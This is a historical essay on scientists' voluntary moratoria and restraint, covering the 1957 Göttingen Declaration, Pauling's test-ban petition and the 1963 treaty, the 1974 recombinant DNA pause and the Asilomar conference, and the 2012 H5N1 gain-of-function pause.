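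In the *Göttingen Declaration*, Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957) explained that a single tactical weapon had an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb, and urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons voluntarily. They refused to take part "in any way" in producing, testing or using atomic weapons, but promised to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy. A German bomb project would have struggled to replace the signers, who included Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, and Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's wartime uranium research.

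But nobody was asking the signers to build a bomb. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and Strauss wanted American ones. In 1958 parliament voted to equip the army to use them, with the warheads staying in American custody. The signers therefore gave up little by making the pledge, and it could not block the policy that had provoked it. It may have made it harder for West Germany to decide later to build its own bomb, though the 1954 promise and the allies' opposition were already strong obstacles. Robert Lorenz, in a dissertation on the eighteen, finds that they had various motives for acting together, and treats the declaration partly as public relations for nuclear physicists.

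### How Pauling collected 11,000 names

Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had turned down an invitation to work on the wartime bomb. He knew no official secrets as a result, so unlike Szilard in 1945, he could publish a petition without the Army's permission.

In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, a doctor and Nobel peace laureate, called for an end to nuclear testing. Pauling took up the call on 15 May in a speech in St Louis. According to Abrams (2000), in *Linus Pauling*, the audience responded so warmly that he wrote an appeal to American scientists that evening. Oregon State University's *Middle Years* names the physicist Edward Condon and the biologist Barry Commoner as co-writers. They posted the appeal to thousands of colleagues, and the National Library of Medicine reports more than 2,000 favourable replies within ten days. President Dwight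 Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence".

Pauling then sought signatures abroad, and in January 1958 he presented 9,235 names, including his own, to the United Nations. Many accounts instead give a later total of 11,021 scientists from 49 countries. The signers wanted an immediate international agreement to stop all nuclear tests, and argued that one was feasible while only three countries had the weapons. Time's *He Believes* objected that the petition did not mention inspection, which turned out to be the hardest problem in the negotiations. The magazine also complained that Pauling stated without qualification that fallout would cause birth defects, when the science was unsettled.

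Pauling was good at publicity. His biographer Tom Hager, in *The Scientist as Celebrity*, compares him to a "one man PR firm", holding press conferences, writing to newspapers and presenting data in ways that were "not incorrect" but dramatic. In 1957, for example, Pauling predicted that the tests already carried out would cause a million early deaths. He could have expressed the same estimate as a risk of roughly one in 3,000 for each person in the world, which sounds far less alarming.

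In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated Communist influence, summoned Pauling and demanded the names of the people who had helped collect signatures for his petition. He refused. The Press' *Anti-Test Campaign* (1960) quotes him as saying that he would not protect himself by "sacrificing the idealistic young people" who had helped. Thomas Dodd, the acting chairman, replied in *The Case of Dr. Pauling* (1960) that a petition was a public act, so its organisers had no right to anonymity, and that fears of reprisals were "preposterous". Pauling had reason to fear reprisals, since the State Department had earlier denied him passports and Caltech's trustees had him removed as head of the chemistry division because of his peace work. His papers at Oregon State University include a handwritten list, apparently from 1960, of everyone he could remember sending him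 copies of the petition.

The senators never cited Pauling for contempt, but in March 1961 the subcommittee accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias". That year it also published a staff report on Pugwash. These actions may have discouraged other scientists from circulating petitions.

### From moratorium to treaty

The American and British governments had tried to keep the question of fallout separate from that of a test ban. Toshihiro Higuchi explains in *Political Fallout* that they supported a purely technical UN committee and commissioned reviews from eminent scientists at home. This backfired in June 1956, when the American and British reviews disagreed sharply about the cancer risk from strontium-90. Campaigners could now argue for stopping the tests as a precaution, since the governments' own experts could not agree that testing was safe. Higuchi thinks the changed understanding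 of fallout, including the UN committee's work, influenced the decisions that led to a moratorium.

American officials seem to have worried more about public opinion than about radioactive fallout. In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear weapons-free world* (Peace and Health Blog, 2023), the historian Lawrence Wittner quotes President Eisenhower telling weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles advised that "political losses" from further tests would outweigh "slight military gains". From November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing.

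Their moratorium had no inspectors and no agreed conditions for ending it. France, which was not part of it, exploded its first three bombs in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the next month it set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design Soviet hydrogen bombs, had pleaded with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for fewer large tests, but he was no more successful than Pauling.

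Meanwhile, negotiations stalled over how to detect secret tests. Governments had for years been secretly tracking the debris that drifts across borders after an atmospheric explosion, but an underground test can look like an earthquake. In Geneva in 1958, scientists from both blocs agreed on a report about detection, but Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that at a later technical conference they split along national lines over instruments, theories and data. In 1959 American researchers published a theory that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavity. The United States insisted on at least eight on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union, whose leaders suspected that the inspections would be used for spying.

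In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The following month Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had co-founded the main American test-ban group, offered to speak to Khrushchev on President John F. Kennedy's behalf. He carried messages between them for months and helped to write the speech in which Kennedy proposed a new approach to the Soviet Union. Talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, and on 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal.

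### Who deserves the credit

Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize that December. Gunnar Jahn, who chaired the prize committee, asked whether anyone believed that governments would have concluded the treaty so soon without a responsible scientist tirelessly publicising the danger. Jahn was defending a controversial choice that he had struggled to get through his own committee.

Historians disagree about how much the scientists mattered. Wittner mainly credits the mass movement, which included scientists but also groups such as Women Strike for Peace. Higuchi gives more weight to the science, arguing that research and public argument together made fallout a hazard that people would no longer accept. Hamblin (2013), in *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, sees only a "tiny impact" from scientific arguments about health and the environment, noting that the nuclear powers hurried to explode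 as many bombs as they could before the 1958 moratorium, and again in 1962. Paul Rubinson's thesis *Containing science* is bleaker still, describing a US government that questioned some scientists' loyalty, promoted the technical objections of others and consistently defeated dissent on nuclear weapons.

Hamblin's evidence makes it hard to believe that leaders feared fallout for its own sake. But he accepts that governments responded to the political problem it caused, and scientists had done much to create that problem. Without their measurements, nobody would have known that the milk contained strontium-90. Measurements may also have had more effect than petitions. In St Louis, for example, researchers collected baby teeth and tested them for strontium-90, which gave parents evidence from their own city. The effect of Pauling's petition is harder to isolate, because Japanese housewives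 had been leading protests since 1954.

The missile crisis probably explains the treaty's timing. Fallout was already a major public issue in 1961 and 1962, when testing peaked, and the treaty followed within ten months of the crisis. The reason for the treaty's scope is less clear. It banned the tests that spread the most fallout, as one would expect if public fear had shaped it, but each side could also detect those tests without sending inspectors. Underground testing made the compromise easier to accept. Higuchi describes how American opponents of arms control developed the technique during the moratorium so they could contain fallout without giving up tests.

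### What changed after 1963

These figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. The atmospheric counts include a few underwater tests.

| Period | US, Soviet and British atmospheric tests | US, Soviet and British underground tests | French and Chinese atmospheric tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 0 |
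| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 | 1 |
| 1962 | 117 | 60 | 0 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 |
| 1964–92 | 0 | 1,199 | 69 |

The three countries that negotiated the treaty never tested in the atmosphere again, which reduced the radioactive fallout reaching people through milk in the 1960s. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980, under international pressure to stop, and no country that has since declared itself a nuclear power has tested above ground.

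The effect on weapons development was much smaller. The campaign changed where governments tested their bombs but did not noticeably slow the development of new ones. The three countries averaged 61 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, compared with 45 a year from 1951 to 1963. They could no longer test anything as large as the 50-megaton bomb, but they had little use for one. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that tests allowed governments to prove new warhead designs and build increasingly sophisticated weapons. The United States later developed missiles that each carried several warheads, and added thousands of warheads to its arsenal. Von Hippel calls the treaty an environmental measure and not an arms-control one. Hamblin calls it above all an arms-control agreement, which describes the negotiators' purpose better than the result.

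The campaign also lost its best argument, because parents who had marched against strontium-90 in milk had less reason to march against underground explosions in Nevada. Wittner observes that public pressure for a complete ban declined. A treaty against all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

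## Recombinant DNA: the moratorium of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off some of their own experiments, whereas Pauling's petition had asked governments to stop testing bombs. The pause that followed lasted seven months and ended with a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast. People arguing about bird flu experiments, edited embryos and mirror-image microbes have since looked back to it.

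### The experiment that Berg put off

To make recombinant DNA, researchers use enzymes to cut DNA from two organisms and join the pieces. They can then attach a gene to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it also copies the foreign gene. According to Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast on the history of science, one bacterium can become 100 billion in a day, which gives researchers many copies of the gene to study.

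At Stanford University, Paul Berg was building such hybrids from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters. He wanted to use the virus to carry genes into animal cells to study how they worked. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, realised that she could also copy the virus's DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the idea on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. He feared the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes from person to person.

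Pollack telephoned Berg, who was annoyed but began asking colleagues what they thought. Many of them were uneasy too, including David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, quotes Baltimore's recollection that they considered the probability of harm small "but could not argue that it was zero". Berg decided he could accept such a risk for himself but not for the people working around him, and he stopped the work in December 1971.

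At that point, one laboratory could prevent the experiment by declining to do it. The original method needed six enzymes, and Mertz doubted that anyone outside Stanford had them all. Mertz soon reduced the number to two. In 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), joined genes using a single cutting enzyme and copied them in *E. coli*. Berg said in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) that their technique "made it possible for anybody to do anything". After that, Berg's own restraint offered no protection unless other scientists also held back.

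### Two letters

Boyer described the new method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. Participants discussed the hazards that evening and the next morning voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences. A smaller majority voted to make the letter public. The chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote that some hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. They suggested a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines "should that seem necessary", but did not ask anyone to stop work.

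The Academy turned to Berg. By then, other scientists were telephoning him to ask for plasmids and other materials. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up. When he asked callers about the risks, they had often not considered them. In April 1974 Berg and a handful of colleagues met at MIT and planned an international conference for the following February. They then realised that researchers might do some of the worrying experiments before the conference, so they decided to ask for a pause.

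*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), published in *Science* on 26 July, made that request with the Academy's backing. The other signatories were Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, Sherman Weissman, Norton Zinder and James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA. The signatories sorted the experiments into three groups.

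| Experiments | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| Type 1: making plasmids that could give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics | Defer |
| Type 2: joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself | Defer |
| Joining animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh carefully; do not undertake lightly |

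They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

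Grace reports that the signatories kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it. They asked colleagues to stop work like Berg's with tumour viruses but left themselves free to continue with the third group of experiments, which used animal DNA. Several of them had already put frog or fruit fly DNA into bacteria, and the letter cites those experiments in its opening paragraph. Grace quotes Roblin's defence that scientists had some idea of how a tumour virus might behave in a bacterium, while their worries about unknown stretches of animal DNA were guesswork. But that reasoning allows the least understood experiments to go ahead.

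### Who stopped

Baltimore put aside his plans to use the technique on polio virus, and laboratories in other countries held back too. Grace agrees with the usual verdict that everyone complied, but the evidence cited for it comes mainly from Berg's later writings, so her study does not independently confirm it.

There are still good reasons to believe compliance was high. The field was small, its best-known members had signed, and they had set a date for the conference at which the pause might end. Researchers who wanted to ignore the letter might also have needed plasmids from the people who wrote it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development, including Szilard's 1939 effort and Asilomar. It concluded that such efforts were more likely in small fields, with support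 from journals and respected scientists and some prospect of government intervention, all of which the biologists had.

### Four days at Asilomar

More than 140 scientists from 16 countries came to Asilomar in late February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Berg and his fellow organisers mixed talks about new results with discussion of hazards, because they thought hazards alone would bore the scientists. Working groups had drafted proposals for different kinds of experiment, but the participants could not agree on what was dangerous, and nobody had measured the risks. Watson, who already regretted signing the letter, wanted to lift the moratorium whether or not the conference agreed on rules.

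The lawyers spoke on the last evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking to take part, explained what scientists and their institutions might face in court if their experiments hurt someone. Alexander Capron, another law professor, told the audience that weighing the risks of research against its benefits was "a social decision" which they were not competent to make alone. Berg told Grace that some of the scientists "blanched". He thought the session changed the outcome, because people who had wanted to carry on as before saw that having no rules could ruin them.

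The organisers worked through the night on a statement. They expected to lose a vote on it, so they planned to avoid one and present the statement to the Academy as their own report. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist on the organising committee, asked for a vote anyway. The participants approved each part by a show of hands, with no more than five or six people against.

Cohen, who voted no, thought this apparent consensus came partly from fear. In an account that Grace quotes, he said people with contrary views "were afraid to say so" and compared the mood to a witch hunt. The vote was a show of hands in front of the field's most powerful figures, the morning after an alarming talk about lawsuits, so it isn't a reliable measure of private opinion. The organisers also revised the text after the vote, and the biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that it differed in several significant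 ways from the draft he had voted on.

### Matching the laboratory to the risk

The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most of the research resume. Its main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment, and it proposed four levels of containment.

| Risk | Example | Precautions |
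|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside than outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside a laboratory |
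| High | Making an organism that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The new idea was to use the organism itself as a barrier. A bacterium that needed nutrients found only in the laboratory should die after escaping, even if someone made a mistake. Some experiments remained off limits, including work with genes from the most dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

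Under the 1974 letter, the moratorium could end once scientists either understood the hazards better or had good enough barriers. The scientists at Asilomar relied on barriers. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survived outside, and some of the weakened strains they were counting on did not exist yet. The geneticist George Church later told Grace that his laboratory had retested strains of this kind and found that they could live on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which made the barrier weaker than the scientists at Asilomar had believed.

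An NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's recommendations as interim rules almost immediately. That summer it drafted permanent guidelines that critics considered weaker than those recommendations. Forty-eight biologists, led by Richard Goldstein of Harvard Medical School, signed a petition in protest, and the committee revised its draft. Unlike Szilard in 1945, the biologists could take their objections directly to policymakers who had not yet made up their minds.

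NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They kept the idea of matching containment to risk but set separate levels of containment, four for laboratories and three for bacteria. Scientists who ignored the guidelines could lose their NIH grants. Companies were not required to follow them, yet Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry did. Berg's explanation was that a company with a laboratory in a residential area couldn't risk its neighbours discovering that it had ignored the safety rules. This is plausible, but Berg and Baltimore had both organised Asilomar and had an interest in believing that companies complied.

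### A breach at San Francisco

A case at UCSF shows how researchers could breach the NIH guidelines without the breach becoming public. Axel Ullrich and his colleagues had put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a plasmid called pBR322. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for the US bioethics commission, reports that the NIH committee had provisionally approved the plasmid in January 1977, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, as the guidelines required. Peter Seeburg, another UCSF researcher, had also used it to copy the rat growth hormone gene.

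Ullrich's group learned of the mistake on 1 March. The head of the laboratory, William Rutter, discussed it with NIH's deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified on 18 April. On 23 May Rutter and a colleague announced at a press conference that they had copied the insulin gene, without mentioning the first attempt.

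That October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the San Francisco group had finished so quickly when a Harvard team was taking much longer on similar work. It also reported the group's claim that they had destroyed the bacteria as soon as they discovered their error, though by Cook-Deegan's dates they waited 18 days.

The experiment posed no known danger, and confusing approval with certification is an understandable mistake. But the researchers had strong reasons to keep quiet, since they were racing Harvard for a famous result and their grants depended on obeying the rules. An NIH committee also oversaw their work. Nobody had such oversight during the 1974 moratorium, so a breach then would have been easier to hide.

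Cook-Deegan also examines a case at Harvard, where researchers did experiments without the required agreement between the university and NIH. In another case he examines, patients in Israel and Italy with an inherited blood disease received recombinant DNA, and the publicity led NIH's committee to start reviewing gene therapy trials. At UCSF, Boyer's next big experiment raised questions about missing permission from the university, which Rutter blamed on sloppy paperwork.

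NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for work with *E. coli*, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations reports that the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, which seems overstated because a 2010 account that Grace quotes still describes them as a condition of NIH funding. Either way, most researchers could soon work with few special restrictions.

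### How much time the field lost

These dates give a rough idea of the delay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1973 | Cohen, Boyer and colleagues publish their method |
| July 1974 | The moratorium begins |
| February 1975 | The Asilomar conference recommends ending it |
| June 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines |
| April 1977 | NIH certifies the plasmid that Ullrich used for his second attempt |
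| 1977 | Boyer and colleagues make the hormone somatostatin in bacteria |
| 1978 | Scientists make human insulin in bacteria |
| 1980 | Human insulin from bacteria enters clinical trials |

The moratorium delayed the deferred experiments by at least seven months, the time between the letter and the conference. Watson remembered "a couple of year delay", which fits the 23 months between the letter and the NIH guidelines. For mammal genes, the conference may have caused a longer delay than the moratorium. The 1974 letter had only urged caution with such genes, but the Asilomar statement said scientists should copy them only in weakened bacteria, using plasmids or viruses that could not easily spread. The San Francisco group had to wait until April 1977 for a certified plasmid that it could use.

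Even then, the rules were only one of the things holding researchers back. Ullrich had the rat insulin gene by 1 March 1977, and his group announced its replacement on 23 May. Waiting for certification and repeating the work delayed the group by about three months, or somewhat more if it had finished the first attempt well before March. Boyer's team made somatostatin with an artificial gene, which avoided one of the main worries about mammal DNA, that it might contain hidden viruses. But chemists had to build the gene first, and that would have taken time whatever the rules were.

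The restricted experiments probably lost between seven months and two years, and useful products such as insulin probably lost less than a year. Both estimates are uncertain because, if every country observed the moratorium, there was no unrestricted country to compare against. The guidelines may also have saved time later by giving universities and local officials a ready answer to people who wanted a ban. The field still grew quickly. By February 1978, by Berg's count, scientists had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA, and by January 1980 NIH was funding over 1,000 projects.

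### Cambridge and Congress

The journalists at Asilomar helped make recombinant DNA a national issue. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council began hearings on the day NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later it imposed a mandatory three-month moratorium, unlike the voluntary one Berg and his colleagues had requested, and it later extended the period to six months.

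The council also appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The members visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research. They recommended letting the work go ahead under rules much like NIH's, and the council agreed early in 1977. Congress passed none of the controls proposed in the 1970s, but Cambridge passed an ordinance and several other towns acted too, although the National Library of Medicine writes that no federal, state or local proposals from that decade became law. A city law applied regardless of who paid for the research, unlike a condition attached to NIH grants.

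In Washington, legislators introduced 16 bills. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison sentences for breaking the NIH rules. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission of eleven members, most of them non-scientists, to license laboratories. Cook-Deegan writes that in March 1977 people considered some kind of law inevitable. Berg and many others lobbied hard against the bills, and in 1978 Kennedy withdrew support for his own.

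The scientists had hoped for this result from the start. Brenner repeatedly warned the participants at Asilomar that the government might step in if they did nothing. Maxine Singer, who had co-written the 1973 letter and helped to organise the conference, wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". Boyer thought the whole exercise looked self-serving. Fear of regulation does not make the safety rules bad, and may even have made them stricter, but it gave the organisers a reason to appear more united and more confident than they were. When one working group disagreed with the main recommendations, the organisers declined to publish its view at length alongside them. Grace cites the historian Sheldon Krimsky's suggestion that they did so to avoid a damaging impression of disagreement.

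It's hard to say how much Asilomar helped defeat the bills. Congress could point to NIH's guidelines in place of a law. By 1978, though, years of research had produced no known accidents, and Berg told Grace that the prospect of commercial products had done much to end interest in a ban. The scientists had also helped create the political threat by publicly warning about their own work. Without the letter, Congress might have taken little notice of recombinant DNA until companies were ready to sell products made with it. But if the public had first learned of the risks from an outsider or an accident, it might have trusted the scientists much less.

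Berg came to doubt his decision to speak out. In March 1977 he told a television interviewer that it had been right at the time but that he was not sure he would make the same choice again. He told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". In February 1978 he drafted a new letter explaining that the evidence had "strikingly altered our assessment" of the danger, but he never published it because the bills were already failing. He grew prouder of Asilomar as he got older, though he still said that he and his colleagues had "bungled things".

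### What the scientists left out

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. He said the latter raised questions of values and politics that would confuse the technical discussion. Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. The working group on plasmids disagreed and called in its report for a treaty against altering microbes for military use.

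Sinsheimer objected within the year. According to Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of genetically modified organisms, he complained that the conference had not openly considered the wider social and ethical consequences of the research, including the possible engineering of human beings. Baltimore and Berg have both argued that the meeting succeeded because its agenda was narrow. They are probably right, since scientists can settle a disagreement about bacteria with experiments but have no special authority on what kinds of people there should be. But the organisers achieved agreement by removing the questions most likely to prevent it. The accidental epidemics that the conference discussed never happened, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that Soviet researchers had used recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, which the conference had not discussed.

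The participants were also judging their own work. Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, points out that most came from fields that would benefit from the research, few from the health sciences and none from environmental groups. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw the risks in other people's experiments "but not in their own". Pollack, whose call had prompted the debate, said he could see the problem because his career did not depend on the technique. He thought that if it had, he would have found a reason not to worry.

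The Cambridge review board's findings are somewhat reassuring, because its members had little to gain from the research and reached much the same conclusion. But they started from rules that scientists had written and relied on scientists to explain them.

Grace thinks that if the experiments had looked much more dangerous, the scientists could have moved some of them into stricter categories, but she finds it unclear whether they would have shut down a large part of their own field. Asilomar didn't test this, because its participants agreed to a short pause and some expensive precautions, and most could expect to be back at work within months.

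### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought people back to Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 300 people came from six continents. They discussed subjects including biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms into the environment and the use of AI in biology.

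This time the participants wrote separate statements instead of trying to agree on a single set of rules. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) reports that they spent three months after the meeting drafting and endorsing these statements, which they called entreaties. The organisers published 27, each supported by at least a tenth of the participants. Since up to nine-tenths could have been indifferent or opposed to a given entreaty, it carries much less weight than the 1975 statement. It is also not binding, and NIH was not waiting to make it a condition of funding.

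One entreaty condemned biological weapons, a subject Baltimore had kept off the agenda in 1975. Yousif Shamoo, a biologist at Rice, explained that the original organisers had thought the recent Biological Weapons Convention largely settled the matter, but states and others had since defied it. Another entreaty dealt with AI. Participants in the AI discussions considered Evo 2, a model that generates genetic sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but within a month of its publication a user had put such data back and posted the altered model online. The developers lacked the influence over their users that Berg had over researchers in 1974, when he could ask most of the relevant people to wait and many of them needed materials from his circle.

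Campaigners and academics disputed the meeting's democratic legitimacy in an open statement and argued that scientists must not regulate themselves, according to *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) on GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops. Capron had told the scientists much the same thing in 1975, the night before they voted.

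## Bird flu experiments: a voluntary pause, rival letters and a funding ban

In 1974, Berg and his colleagues asked other biologists not to start certain experiments. When flu researchers announced their own pause in January 2012, two teams had already done the disputed work and were waiting to publish it.

### The ferret studies

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it from infected birds, and it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams reported altered versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, led the other. NIH had paid for both studies.

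Biologists call this gain-of-function research. Broadly, the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such changes are harmless. In the argument over flu, it came to mean making a pathogen deadlier, more transmissible or able to infect new species. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, by Gerald Epstein of the RAND Corporation, says this ambiguity complicated American policy for a decade.

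The teams wanted to know which genetic changes would let H5N1 spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in wild strains. Critics feared that the new viruses might escape, or that the papers would help someone make a weapon. Fouchier's own remarks did little to reassure them. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the experiment "stupid" and the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

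In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* remove key details from the papers before publishing them. The recommendation was not binding. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, scientists knew of no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after they had been submitted for publication. The journals agreed in principle, provided that scientists who needed the details could still get them.

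### Sixty days that became a year

On 20 January 2012 both journals published a letter from 39 flu researchers, with Fouchier as lead signer. They agreed to a 60-day pause on any work likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and on experiments with the live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue, and the letter did not mention delaying the two papers.

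*Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that Fouchier, Kawaoka and Paul Keim, who chaired the advisory board, promoted the idea. Adolfo García-Sastre, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, helped initiate the letter. He was willing to pause experiments but not to censor results, and TheBlaze's *Scientists put controversial research with deadly lab bred bird flu on hold* (2012) reports that on the same day he was among a group petitioning the government to let the papers appear in full.

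The organisers partly modelled their pause on the Asilomar moratorium, but their letter was much more defensive than Berg's. Berg's group had admitted that nobody knew how large the risk was, whereas the flu researchers assured the public that their experiments had been safe. They wrote of a "perceived fear" that the viruses might escape and wanted time to "clearly explain the benefits" of the work. Fouchier said "It's a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that they were worried about the government stopping the research.

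Getting researchers to comply was probably easy. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had sponsored both studies, said few people did such work and expected most of them to sign. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also promised to observe the pause, so an American researcher who ignored it would have been defying the country's main funder of such research. The signatories later wrote that flu investigators had agreed to the pause and its extension, but as with the 1974 moratorium, the evidence that everyone stopped comes largely from the people who had promised to stop.

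Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, rightly doubted that 60 days was long enough to agree on an international plan. In February a meeting convened by the World Health Organization recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. This replaced a fixed date with a much vaguer endpoint, since each country had its own authorities and nobody had said how many of them needed to decide.

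Meanwhile the dispute over publication ended in the researchers' favour. In March the advisory board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of one and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the other. The journals published both that spring and summer, during the pause. The researchers had paused their experiments but not publication, so the pause did nothing about the board's original worry that the published details could help someone cause harm. Breit's committee had done the reverse in 1940, withholding papers on fission while the research went on.

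In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) called for work to resume in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*. They argued that it would be unreasonable to wait for every country, but that scientists should not restart where their own government had yet to decide. They wanted to do more experiments, including a search for further mutations that help the virus adapt to mammals. They also wanted to find out whether adapting to mammals made it less deadly, which shows how uncertain the danger still was. In January 2013, the 39 original signatories and one more declared the moratorium over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, writing that its aims had been met "in some countries" and nearly met in others.

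### What changed during the pause

The Dutch government's advisers decided that the conditions in Fouchier's original permit were still adequate. Canada's public health agency, however, classed H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people among the most dangerous pathogens and required the highest level of containment for them.

In March 2012 the United States introduced extra review for federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins when scientists could reasonably expect the work to have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The ferret studies would have needed this review. The policy revived a recommendation that the advisory board had made in 2007, so the moratorium had little to do with its content, though the uproar over the papers probably explains its timing.

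The more important change came on 21 February 2013, about a month after the moratorium ended. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released new rules covering H5N1 and other pathogens, including a framework for deciding whether to fund experiments like the ferret studies. NIH had shown flu researchers a draft of the framework at a meeting in December, and the researchers had cited that meeting as a reason to resume work. The framework sent such proposals to the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, and set seven conditions for funding them. For instance, researchers had to show that no safer method could answer the same question.

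Epstein considers the first condition, that the virus be one nature could produce, the most important, and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that would never arise outside a laboratory protects nobody, because the only likely way it could start a pandemic is by escaping from one. If the virus might arise naturally, studying it has a possible benefit to weigh against the risk of an accident. This condition would not have ruled out the ferret studies, whose purpose was to find out what H5N1 might become.

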